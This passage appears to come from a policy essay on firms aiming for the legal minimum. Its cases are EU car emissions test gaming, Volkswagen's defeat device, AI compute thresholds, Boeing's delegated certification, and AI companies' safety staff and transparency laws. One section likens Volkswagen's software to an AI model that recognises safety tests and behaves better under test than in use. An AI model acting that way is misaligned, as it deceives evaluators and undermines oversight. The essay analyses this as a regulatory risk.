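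Some of the gap has innocent causes, such as the spread of air conditioning, which is off during the test. But Tietge and colleagues cite studies that attribute most of its growth to carmakers optimising for the test and exploiting its loopholes. The gap also tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, as we would expect if engineers were fitting each new design to the test.

The test had been in use for years before the gap became large. The gap widened by about one percentage point a year until 2007 and by about three a year from then until 2015. A fixed test gives firms time to learn how to do well on it, but carmakers used that time much more once fines and taxes depended on the result. The German banks' risk estimates also went wrong once those estimates began to determine how much capital the banks had to hold.

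The industry met the 130-gram target two years early, and by 2016 its official average was 9 percent below the target. Carmakers probably did this more to prepare for the stricter target due in 2020 than out of voluntary restraint. In 2017 the official average did not fall, for the first time on record. Tietge and colleagues suggest that carmakers were under little pressure because they had already met one target and the next was not due until 2020. If so, they were aiming for the legal minimum, although buyers' shift away from diesel cars, which tend to emit less carbon dioxide, may also have kept the average from falling.

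### Who gained from the gaming

Reynaert (2021), in *Abatement Strategies and the Cost of Environmental Regulation*, tried to separate real improvements from gaming of the emissions test. After the EU announced the standard in 2007, carmakers' technology appeared to improve twice as fast as before, but only 30 percent of the extra improvement carried over to actual driving. Reynaert estimates that the standard cut actual emissions by 5 percent, compared with the EU's target of 18 percent. In Reynaert's model, stricter testing would have made cars more expensive but cut emissions enough to make the policy worthwhile.

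Reynaert and Sallee used records of fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. The gap between on-road and official fuel consumption rose from around 12 percent for cars released in the late 1990s to almost 55 percent for those released in 2014. It grew at all ten of the brands they compared, and the differences between individual models did not grow, so the shift was industry-wide. The EU limit applied to each firm's average emissions, which gave carmakers a reason to game the test for every model they sold.

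Car buyers may even have gained from the gaming. Reynaert and Sallee simulated a rule requiring a 5 percent cut in fuel consumption and compared carmakers that meet it honestly with carmakers that meet it entirely by gaming. They assumed buyers believed the false figures.

| Effect of gaming on buyers | Euros per household |
|---|---|
| Loss from choosing a car on false information | −17 |
| Gain from lower prices, because carmakers avoid the cost of complying | +232 |
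| Total | +215 |

In the simulation, gaming the tests made average fuel consumption about 6 percent higher than under honest compliance, and carmakers sold more cars. The extra pollution harmed other people. Buyers also lost in a version where better technology would have saved them more in fuel than it cost, because gaming meant they didn't get that technology.

Tietge and colleagues estimate that the gap cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. This is compatible with Reynaert and Sallee's result because the two measure different things. The €400 is the difference between a driver's fuel bill and what the label implied, whereas Reynaert and Sallee compare the driver's position with one in which cars had accurate official figures but cost more. Governments also lost revenue, because they based car taxes on the official figures. Tietge and colleagues cite an estimate of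 €10 billion across 11 countries in 2016.

Honest carmakers were at a disadvantage because they had to spend more to reach the same official figure. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulation, the regulation roughly tripled a single firm's gain from gaming the test when all the others were honest. AI companies could face the same temptation if a law made their sales depend on a safety test. Their customers might not object either, if gaming the test gave them a cheaper or earlier model and most of the added risk fell on other people.

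### Volkswagen's cars could recognise a test

In September 2015 the EPA accused Volkswagen of installing a "defeat device" in its diesel cars. The software turned a car's pollution controls fully on only when it detected a laboratory test. In normal driving, some cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software, and in 2017 it pleaded guilty to criminal charges in the US.

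The Volkswagen scandal concerned nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, so it doesn't explain the widening gap in carbon dioxide. Volkswagen also broke an explicit ban on devices that weaken pollution controls in normal use, so prosecutors could punish it. But the rules didn't prohibit carmakers from taping over the seams of a test car, so regulators could stop that only by rewriting the test.

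The boundary is less clear in engineering than in law. An engine tuned to the test's speeds saves fuel whenever somebody drives at those speeds, even if few people do. Volkswagen's software made the car behave differently under the same driving conditions when it did not detect a test.

A similar line could separate training an AI model on material that resembles a known safety test from deliberately making the model behave well only when it detects a test. A model can also learn to recognise tests on its own, so it may perform better in tests than in ordinary use, as Volkswagen's cars did, even when nobody has cheated.

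### What the new test and the fuel meters changed

In 2017 the EU began to replace the old test with a more realistic one, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, found that for cars first registered in 2018, emissions reported by drivers were 30 percent above the official figure under the old test and about 8 percent above it under the new one.

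The gap then began to grow again, reaching about 12 percent for cars registered in 2023. The carmakers' association had objected to figures based on drivers' reports and said that only data from on-board meters were official, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*. New cars have carried such meters since 2021. Díaz and colleagues analysed meter readings from about 8 million cars. Excluding plug-in hybrids, the gap was 18 percent for 2021 cars and 19 percent for 2023 cars, larger than drivers' reports had shown, probably because the meter data include many company cars, which usually have larger gaps.

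The gap between official and on-road emissions was far larger for plug-in hybrids, which can run on a charged battery or fuel. The 2023 models emitted about five times their official figure on the road, mainly because the test assumes people drive on electricity much more than they do. A carmaker can lower its official average by selling more of these cars, even if their owners never charge them.

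As a result, official figures greatly overstate the fall in emissions from new cars. Between 2018 and 2023 their average official emissions fell by 28 percent, but Díaz and colleagues estimate that their emissions on the road fell by 15 percent. Almost all of the real improvement came from sales of battery electric cars. Among cars that burn fuel, official emissions fell by 16 percent and emissions on the road by 1 percent.

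The meters have exposed the problem, but so far they haven't given carmakers much reason to fix it, because compliance still depends on the laboratory figures. The EU now requires national authorities to verify the official figures by testing cars already in use, according to the European Commission. The Commission must also publish a method by 31 December 2026 for using road data to adjust each carmaker's average, starting in 2030, according to the European Environment Agency. Díaz and colleagues propose lowering a carmaker's future target in proportion to any growth in the gap between its laboratory and road figures, possibly from 2027. A firm that gamed the test would then have to make up the difference later.

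### Does speed protect AI from this?

The number of products released between revisions of a test may matter more than the number of years. Suppose a carmaker redesigns each model every seven years and an AI company releases a new model every four months. The AI company would go through three generations in one year, which would take the carmaker 21 years. Regulators who revise an AI test every year, which is very fast by the standards of car regulation, may therefore give developers as many chances to learn the test as European carmakers had.

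Rapid change can still make a test harder to game. If a new kind of danger appears and the regulator replaces the test, the work a company did to pass the old one may be wasted. But if the test stays the same while the technology changes, companies can learn the test and also find it easier to pass with each new model. Rapid change therefore gives little reason to expect AI companies to be less likely to aim for the legal minimum, unless regulators also revise the rules quickly.

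### Counting operations

The best-known fixed numbers in AI law are thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", and so needs extra safety measures, if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26.

For most language models, a simple formula gives a good estimate of the main training run:

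operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters (essentially the model's weights) and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. That is almost four times the EU's threshold but well below California's.

These thresholds determine which models the safety rules cover, whereas the car emissions limit set a level that carmakers had to meet. A threshold can therefore become outdated in two opposite ways. As companies buy more computing power, it covers more models, including some that are no longer near the frontier. Models with dangerous abilities may also fall below it as companies find more efficient ways to train.

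The first kind of ageing is fast. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows about fivefold a year, or tenfold in about 17 months. Before the EU's rules took effect in August 2025, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a lobbying paper, asked the EU to raise its threshold tenfold, to 10^26. If that growth continued, the largest models would have exceeded the higher threshold after about 17 months by as much as they exceeded the old one at the start.

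The second kind of ageing is harder to see, because the count of operations does not measure how well a company used them. xAI's Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. Companies also run many experiments to find better training methods, and they can make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer before it answers, a gain that training compute does not measure.

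A developer can also use a large model to write training data for a smaller one. The EU's guidelines include the operations used to generate that data in the smaller model's count. The lobbying paper asked regulators to drop this requirement, arguing that companies cannot isolate the operations behind the data that ends up in training. Without the requirement, a small model could gain much of a large one's ability while its official count stayed low.

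According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, the Commission accepts that compute is an imperfect proxy and says it may change its approach. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that the thresholds may quickly become a poor guide to risk.

### Which models are over the line?

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 publicly known models that it believed had taken at least 10^25 operations to train. It gave numerical estimates for 25 of them, and only two were above 10^26.

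| Model | Estimated operations | Epoch AI's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision |
| GPT-4.5 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision |

Epoch AI's later statements are hard to reconcile. Its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about ten notable models above 10^26 by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Yet in July 2026 the group still named Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, as the largest known training run, barely larger than that of Grok-3, which xAI had released in February 2025. If the largest run had grown fivefold each year, it would have been nearly ten times the size of Grok-3's by July 2026.

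Companies may have carried out larger runs without publishing the figures, or spent the extra computing power on experiments and other kinds of training. Today's leading models very probably exceed both thresholds, but nobody outside the companies and the authorities they report to can give a reliable list. When Epoch AI has to infer a model's compute from its test scores, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. It puts Claude 3 Opus at 1.6 × 10^25, so with an error of that size the model's true figure could be below the EU's threshold.

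### Has any developer stayed below on purpose?

There is no well-documented case of a developer deliberately keeping a model below a compute threshold. Doing so would be easy, because companies allocate computing power before they start training and so know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. The AI Act itself makes this point, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Deliberate avoidance would also be hard to detect, because a company that stopped at 9 × 10^24 operations could say it had run out of budget, and outside estimates are too rough to show whether models cluster just below the threshold.

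The largest developers have little reason to try to stay below the EU's threshold for training compute. Grok-3 used about 46 times that amount, and shrinking it to fit would probably have cost xAI far more than compliance. Staying below the threshold doesn't guarantee exemption, because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk. A company above the threshold can also try to avoid the extra duties by arguing that its model is safe enough.

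Avoidance is more plausible among companies that adapt other developers' models. HumanXAI (2026), a little-known blog, advises them to set a hard limit on compute below the regulatory threshold before they begin. This is evidence that the idea is circulating, but not that anyone has followed it. The lobbying paper describes a worse possibility. The EU was considering whether to add the compute for a modification to the compute for the original model, and the paper warned that a company just below the threshold might then skip a small safety improvement to avoid crossing it. The paper argued for a looser rule, but the incentive it describes is real.

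### Rules that move with practice

Lawmakers can try to stop rules from ageing by tying them to current practice or requiring regular reviews. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them with methods that reflect the state of the art, and the Code of Practice sets out this duty in more detail. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their safety frameworks at least once a year. It also requires California's technology department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, including the compute threshold, but any update would still require legislators to act.

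A "state of the art" rule can't become outdated the way the old car test did, because it contains no fixed procedure for companies to learn. Its weakness in AI is that the companies it binds do much of the work that defines the state of the art. Suppose six companies each score 60 on the quality of their safety testing, and next year's minimum equals this year's average. If they all aim for the minimum, it stays at 60 however many times the regulator updates it. If one company reaches 72 and the others stay at 60, the minimum rises only to 62.

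The regulator could instead set the minimum at the best company's level. That would raise it to 72, but it would also give the leader a reason to hold back. With so few companies, each one's choice has a large effect on the minimum, so they could keep it low without conspiring if each waited for the others.

An annual review is similarly limited when a company reviews its own document, because the company can update the date, the model names and the list of tests without making the tests harder to pass.

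Rules that move with a benchmark work better when the regulated firms do not control the benchmark. Under the proposed correction for cars, for example, a carmaker's target would depend partly on readings from fuel meters in its customers' cars. For AI, regulators could define the state of the art as the strongest methods that independent researchers have demonstrated, whether or not any company uses them yet. If outside evaluators got a model to show a dangerous ability that its developer's tests had missed, every developer would have to adopt the evaluators' method.

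Regulators can also keep a standard fixed while changing the test, as IIHS does when it picks at random which side of a roof to crush. Reynaert recommends realistic, randomised emissions tests enforced by third parties, according to the trade magazine Lubes'n'Greases. An AI regulator could keep the required level of safety the same for years but draw new test questions and scenarios for each model.

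## Boeing's in-house certifiers and the safety researchers inside AI companies

AI companies employ many safety researchers, some of whom took the job because they feared what AI might do. If their employer tried to cut back to the legal minimum, they could object, and resign if it went ahead. This might be a reason to expect AI companies to stay above the minimum. The paper mills offer some support, because mills whose managers believed in environmental spending for its own sake polluted much less than those whose managers mainly followed the rules. But those managers were in charge of their mills, and few safety researchers have that authority at an AI company.

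Boeing is a useful test of this idea. American law lets some of its engineers act for the regulator, a power that AI safety researchers lack. Investigators have documented what those engineers did while Boeing developed the 737 MAX.

### Engineers who work for Boeing and act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new American airliner. It doesn't have enough engineers to check everything, so it delegates much of the work to qualified employees of the manufacturer. During the development of the 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. Boeing had to show that each part of the aircraft complied with the rules, and for delegated tasks a representative decided on the FAA's behalf whether the part complied. The FAA was supposed to review the representatives' work, concentrating on the greatest risks, and certify the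 aircraft if it met the minimum standards.

The FAA introduced the current version of this system in 2005. It meant to delegate the certification of familiar, low-risk designs and keep new or safety-critical ones for itself. In 2013 it delegated 28 of the 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX. By November 2016, four months before the FAA certified the aircraft, Boeing's employees were responsible for 79 of 91 tasks. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

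Boeing surveyed its representatives that same November, and 39 percent of respondents perceived "undue pressure", while 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey can't show that pressure changed any particular decision, and people who felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But Boeing ran the survey itself, so its staff had some reason to understate the problem. The FAA sent Boeing two letters of investigation, in June 2019 and March 2020, about possible undue pressure on these employees, according to Claims Journal (2020).

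### What the representatives knew about MCAS

The 737 MAX had larger engines than its predecessor, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added MCAS to compensate, software that automatically pushed the nose down. A reading from a single sensor could trigger it, and most pilots did not know it existed. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight, which crashed into the Java Sea. Less than five months later, a false reading set it off on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which also crashed. The crashes killed 346 people.

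Boeing's representatives had known about some of the dangers for years. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume pilots will react within four seconds. Four representatives knew about the test, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA.

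In 2013, a representative agreed to a plan not to emphasise that MCAS was a new function. Boeing feared that emphasising this would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training, and it wanted to spare airlines the expense of simulator training. According to a letter from the chairs of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing officials also told the FAA at least twice that MCAS did not need to be in the flight manual because it operated only far outside normal flight.

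In 2016, a representative raised the right questions inside Boeing, asking whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and what would happen if its sensor failed. Colleagues dismissed these concerns or failed to investigate them properly, and the representative did not pass them on to the FAA.

The four representatives probably stayed silent about the simulator test for a shared reason. If each independently had an even chance of telling the FAA, all four would have stayed silent only about 6 percent of the time. One likely reason is that no rule required Boeing to share the result. If so, a fifth representative under the same rules would have made little difference.

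Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX complied with the regulations. If it did, the representatives had fulfilled their legal duty to check that the aircraft met the legal minimum. The representative who saw a danger in 2016 had no authority to demand more. In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose more safety-critical information to the FAA, gave the FAA more control over who may serve as a representative, and allowed it to fine managers who interfere with representatives.

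### The case for delegation

Engineers who design an aircraft know it better than any outsider, and that knowledge has become more valuable as aircraft have become more complex. The FAA has delegated certification work to manufacturers for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries do the same. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

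Flying also became much safer under this system. Over the 20 years to 2018, US airline deaths per 100 million passengers fell by 95 percent. Dan Elwell, then acting head of the FAA, said in 2019 that American airlines had carried 7 billion passengers in ten years with one fatality.

This record shows that a very safe industry can rely heavily on delegation, but not that delegation made flying safe, because engines, cockpit warnings and pilot training all improved over the same period. Elwell's figure also leaves out the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes because neither airline was American, though both were flying American-made aircraft. The committee argues that the good record made Boeing and the FAA complacent and led them to treat compliance as if it were safety.

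Bringing the work back into the FAA would not have guaranteed independence either, because a government engineer can also have a manager who wants the aircraft approved. The committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, over rudder cables on the 737 MAX and lightning protection on the 787. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 49 percent of respondents believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent gave fear of retribution as a reason why employees don't report them.

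### How compliance staff shape what a law means

Boeing's representatives worked with detailed technical standards. Laws on AI safety are much vaguer, so the people who carry them out inside companies have more influence over what the laws mean. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist at the University of California, Berkeley, spent decades studying how people inside companies shaped the meaning of American civil rights law.

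The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating but said little about what they had to do to comply. Personnel managers responded with equal-opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how these measures spread. She argued that employers adopted them partly to show commitment to the law, and that the measures could satisfy outsiders while leaving managers free to carry on much as before.

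Edelman and two colleagues then interviewed people who handled discrimination complaints at ten large organisations. These handlers tended to treat a complaint as a case of bad management or a personality clash. This often helped settle the dispute, but it turned a question about someone's legal rights into one about how to restore good relations at work.

The courts gradually accepted the employers' view of compliance. Writers in personnel journals had promised that internal complaint procedures would protect employers from lawsuits well before judges generally agreed. In 1998 the Supreme Court allowed employers to defend themselves against some harassment claims partly by showing that they had such a procedure. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed about a thousand federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly took the existence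 of these procedures as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether they worked.

Compliance staff can also push a company to do more than the law requires. Another study by Edelman and colleagues found that personnel and legal journals had exaggerated the threat of lawsuits over unfair dismissal. The exaggeration made personnel staff more important and gave employers a reason to treat workers more carefully than the courts required.

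Some of the measures also worked. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly followed 708 American workplaces over three decades for their 2006 study *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* Employers that made particular people responsible for diversity saw the broadest increases in the number of women and Black Americans in management, while diversity training did much less. An internal office can therefore affect outcomes if its staff are held responsible for them.

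AI safety staff have a similar opportunity to define compliance, because developers write the frameworks that the law requires of them. If regulators lack the expertise to judge a framework, they may start to check whether the company has a safety committee, a set of tests and a signed report. Companies could then satisfy the law with whatever their safety staff already produce, as employers did with complaint procedures.

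### What AI safety researchers can and can't stop

Safety researchers at AI companies differ from Boeing's representatives in ways that point in opposite directions.

| | Boeing's representatives | AI safety researchers |
|---|---|---|
| What they control | Can refuse to find that a design complies | Run tests and give advice, but executives usually decide on release |
| Whom they answer to | Boeing and the FAA | Their employer |
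| How easily they can leave | Few other firms build airliners | Rivals, start-ups and nonprofits want to hire them |
| Whether their work improves the product | Sometimes, though extra pilot training makes an aircraft harder to sell | Often, because a model that follows instructions is also more useful |

At OpenAI, for example, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders make the decision, and they can also reorganise the safety staff. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 with a pledge of 20 percent of the company's computing power, and dissolved it in May 2024 after both its leaders left, according to The Next Web. It dissolved its AGI Readiness team that October and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026. These changes show that safety researchers' authority lasts only as long as executives want it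 to. They don't prove that the company does less safety work, since researchers can sometimes influence a product more from inside the team that builds it.

Researchers who can easily leave have some bargaining power, because the company may struggle to replace them. But resigning can also weaken the cautious side. Suppose three of the five people advising on a release want to delay it. If one of the three resigns in protest and the company appoints someone who favours release, most of the advisers will now favour release. A threat to resign is more useful than a resignation, provided that executives believe it and would mind losing the researcher.

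Much safety work also helps sell the product. Customers don't want an AI agent that ignores their instructions or deletes their files, so a company has commercial reasons to pay for research that prevents this, whatever the law requires. Work that can only delay a release or make it more expensive, such as a longer search for dangerous abilities, depends much more on the researchers' influence. In that respect it resembles the simulator training that Boeing wanted to avoid.

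### A letter that employers could sign

The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It had 1,134 signatures that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more people signed later. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

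The letter shows that concern about safety is widespread inside AI companies and extends to their leaders. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist signed it, and both companies issued statements supporting it, according to SmarterX. But it contained no requests to the companies themselves. A company could endorse it and keep training the same model, so the letter is weak evidence that staff can make a company do something it doesn't want to do.

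A better test came in early 2026, when nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter urging their companies to resist pressure from the American military to loosen limits on how it could use their models, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior member of its robotics team, then resigned on "principle", according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). The dispute was about military use rather than safety testing, but it shows that even a letter with many signatures can do little when a company's leaders disagree.

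### People who left

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, accusing it and OpenAI, his previous employer, of "gambling with our lives". He told Axios that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest and no longer had anything to gain from raising the company's value (Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026)). That makes his sincerity hard to doubt. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, not on safety. He also said he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would have to later.

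Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, responded that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He also put the chance of human extinction within a decade above one in ten. He said this publicly and kept his job, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of open disagreement. But the company is still building the models even though the person who leads its alignment research is very worried.

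Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned. The timing suggests that pressure from staff may have contributed to this, but he had signed the employees' letter in July, so he may already have been planning to call for one.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI offers more evidence about daily practice. He had worked there for three and a half years and led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay for The Atlantic, he called the company's culture "broken". He argued that OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as models become more capable (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*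 (2026)). He wanted AI companies to work with the rigour of nuclear plants.

OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety measures. It had also delayed a model's release over safety concerns, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). That is evidence that OpenAI sometimes holds back, but it doesn't show whether the delay was due to researchers inside the company or to the July hacking incident and the public attention that followed.

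In early October, news also broke that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the July incident. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

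Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared. A company has good reasons to protect its secrets, including any that would help someone steal a model. But whoever is right, the firings could discourage other researchers from speaking up. The three wrote that former colleagues had become "afraid to speak" (Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026)). If that is true, OpenAI's remaining researchers are in a similar position to the Boeing representatives who feared what would happen if they reported pressure.

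### Should safety researchers stay?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), a pioneer of modern AI, urged safety researchers to quit. He argued that the companies' safety efforts are not doing enough to slow a dangerous race, because those efforts sometimes conflict with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He conceded that people inside have far more information and resources than the public. He has a stake in whether researchers leave, since he founded LawZero, a nonprofit that builds AI intended to be safe by design, and invited them to join organisations like it.

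Joe Benton had already made such a move, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that many of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies believe less conscientious people would replace them if they stopped. He thinks outside checks could change the companies' incentives, and he wants independent assessors to verify that safety frameworks meet minimum standards.

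The disagreement is mostly about what one more researcher changes. If executives act on safety advice, the next model will be more dangerous when a good researcher leaves. If they would release the model on the same day anyway, the researcher's main contribution may be to make the company look careful. Neither Bengio nor his critics can observe what a company would have done without its safety team, and the answer probably varies by company and by decision. For example, advice on how to train a model to refuse dangerous requests may have a large effect even at a company that ignores advice to delay the model's release.

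Outside organisations also need people inside AI companies who will talk to them. METR can learn much more from a company whose researchers know what to show it. If everyone who worried about safety left, the outside assessors Benton wants would have fewer allies and might not know which questions to ask.

### Who may speak under SB 53

California's SB 53 gives some of these people legal protection. Since January 2026 it has protected employees who assess the risk of critical safety incidents, according to CalMatters. It also covers those responsible for managing or addressing that risk.

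Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate, and the company may not retaliate. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. If the employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous way to report concerns internally, give the person who reported a concern monthly updates, and brief their officers and directors every quarter.

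These rules would have helped in the Boeing case, because an anonymous report that reached the directors would have been harder for colleagues to dismiss than the questions a representative raised in 2016.

But late amendments narrowed who the law protects and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). Earlier versions of the bill had covered contractors and unpaid advisers as well as employees. AI companies often hire outsiders to attack their models before release, so these clauses now exclude some of the people most likely to find a danger. They also exclude most of a company's engineers, who may notice a problem that nobody is assigned to assess.

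The recent cases show where the gaps are:

- Coxon did pretraining research, so SB 53 probably would not have covered him. His warning was also about what AI companies might do later, and he made it to the public.
- Robinson's work on safety reports might have qualified him, but "the culture is broken" is neither a breach of SB 53 nor a specific danger, and a magazine is not one of the recipients the law lists.
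- Korbak, Wang and Balesni worked on safety, but METR is not on the list of recipients either. Even if a researcher told METR about a serious danger, these clauses would not clearly protect the disclosure.

Other California law fills some of the gaps by protecting any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government. But it does little for someone who sees a danger that breaks no law, and SB 53 leaves many such dangers legal. SB 53 also permits employees to speak up but doesn't require it, so the Boeing representatives who knew about the simulator test might well have stayed silent under a law like it.

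### When insiders raise practice and when they only lend credibility

Insiders have the most influence when a release can't go ahead without their agreement. Boeing's representatives had that power, but only over compliance with the legal minimum. A safety researcher who could hold back a model until executives overruled the decision in writing would have less formal power than a representative, but could use it to ask for more than the law requires. Directors or outside evaluators could also examine the written record. Similarly, Kalev and colleagues found that employers made more progress on diversity when particular people had to answer for the result.

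A safety team without any such power can still make a company look more careful than it is. Suppose one new model in ten is unsafe, and the team approves 95 percent of the safe models. If it also approves 90 percent of the unsafe ones, perhaps because its members know that executives will go ahead regardless, an approved model still has a 9.5 percent chance of being unsafe. If it approves only 20 percent of the unsafe ones, that chance falls to 2.3 percent. The public sees the same approval and the same published safety report in both cases.

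Outsiders could begin to tell the difference if companies disclosed how often their safety staff asked for a delay, a stronger safeguard or another round of tests, and what happened next. They could then ask how many times a researcher's objection changed one of the 12 launches whose safety reports Robinson worked on.

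## State transparency laws: one document for the law, another for company policy

Since 1 January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. Anthropic and OpenAI already had voluntary safety policies, but each wrote a second document to meet the law. A company with two documents can keep its most ambitious promises in the voluntary one, which carries no legal penalty. An observer has to compare both documents with what the company promised before the law took effect to judge whether it aims for the legal minimum.

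### What California requires

SB 53 places its heaviest duties on frontier developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe the company's approach to ten subjects, including how it decides that a model is dangerous, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. It covers catastrophic risks, in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

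The legal minimum therefore has two parts. The first is the same for every large developer and consists mostly of publication requirements. Each company writes the second itself, because SB 53 requires it to follow its own framework but doesn't specify how strict the thresholds or safeguards must be. A company can lower the second part by rewriting its framework. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval.

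Companies must also publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can meet these requirements with a system card, the safety report that many already published with each model, if it includes this information. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and sets rules on incident reports and whistleblowers.

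The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher considers the fine far too small to deter companies this large. Anthropic's annual revenue was reportedly nearing $20 billion when she wrote, so it earned $1 million about every 26 minutes. Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that has accused several AI companies of breaking their promises. A public finding that a company broke the law could hurt it much more than the fine, by damaging trust in the company and drawing attention from other regulators.

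The state has no routine way of finding violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. By January 2027, the attorney general will begin publishing anonymised annual reports on what whistleblowers disclose, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). But Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains that legislators removed a power for the attorney general to make rules under the law. According to *Trust but Verify*, one of the choices California faces as it implements the law is how detailed the frameworks should be.

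### New York, Illinois and the duty to hire an auditor

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. Both laws resemble California's, but CSIS found some important differences.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Signed September 2025, in force since January 2026 | Signed December 2025 | Approved by June 2026 |
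| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit or evaluation | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Optional, but the company must disclose whether it used one | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |

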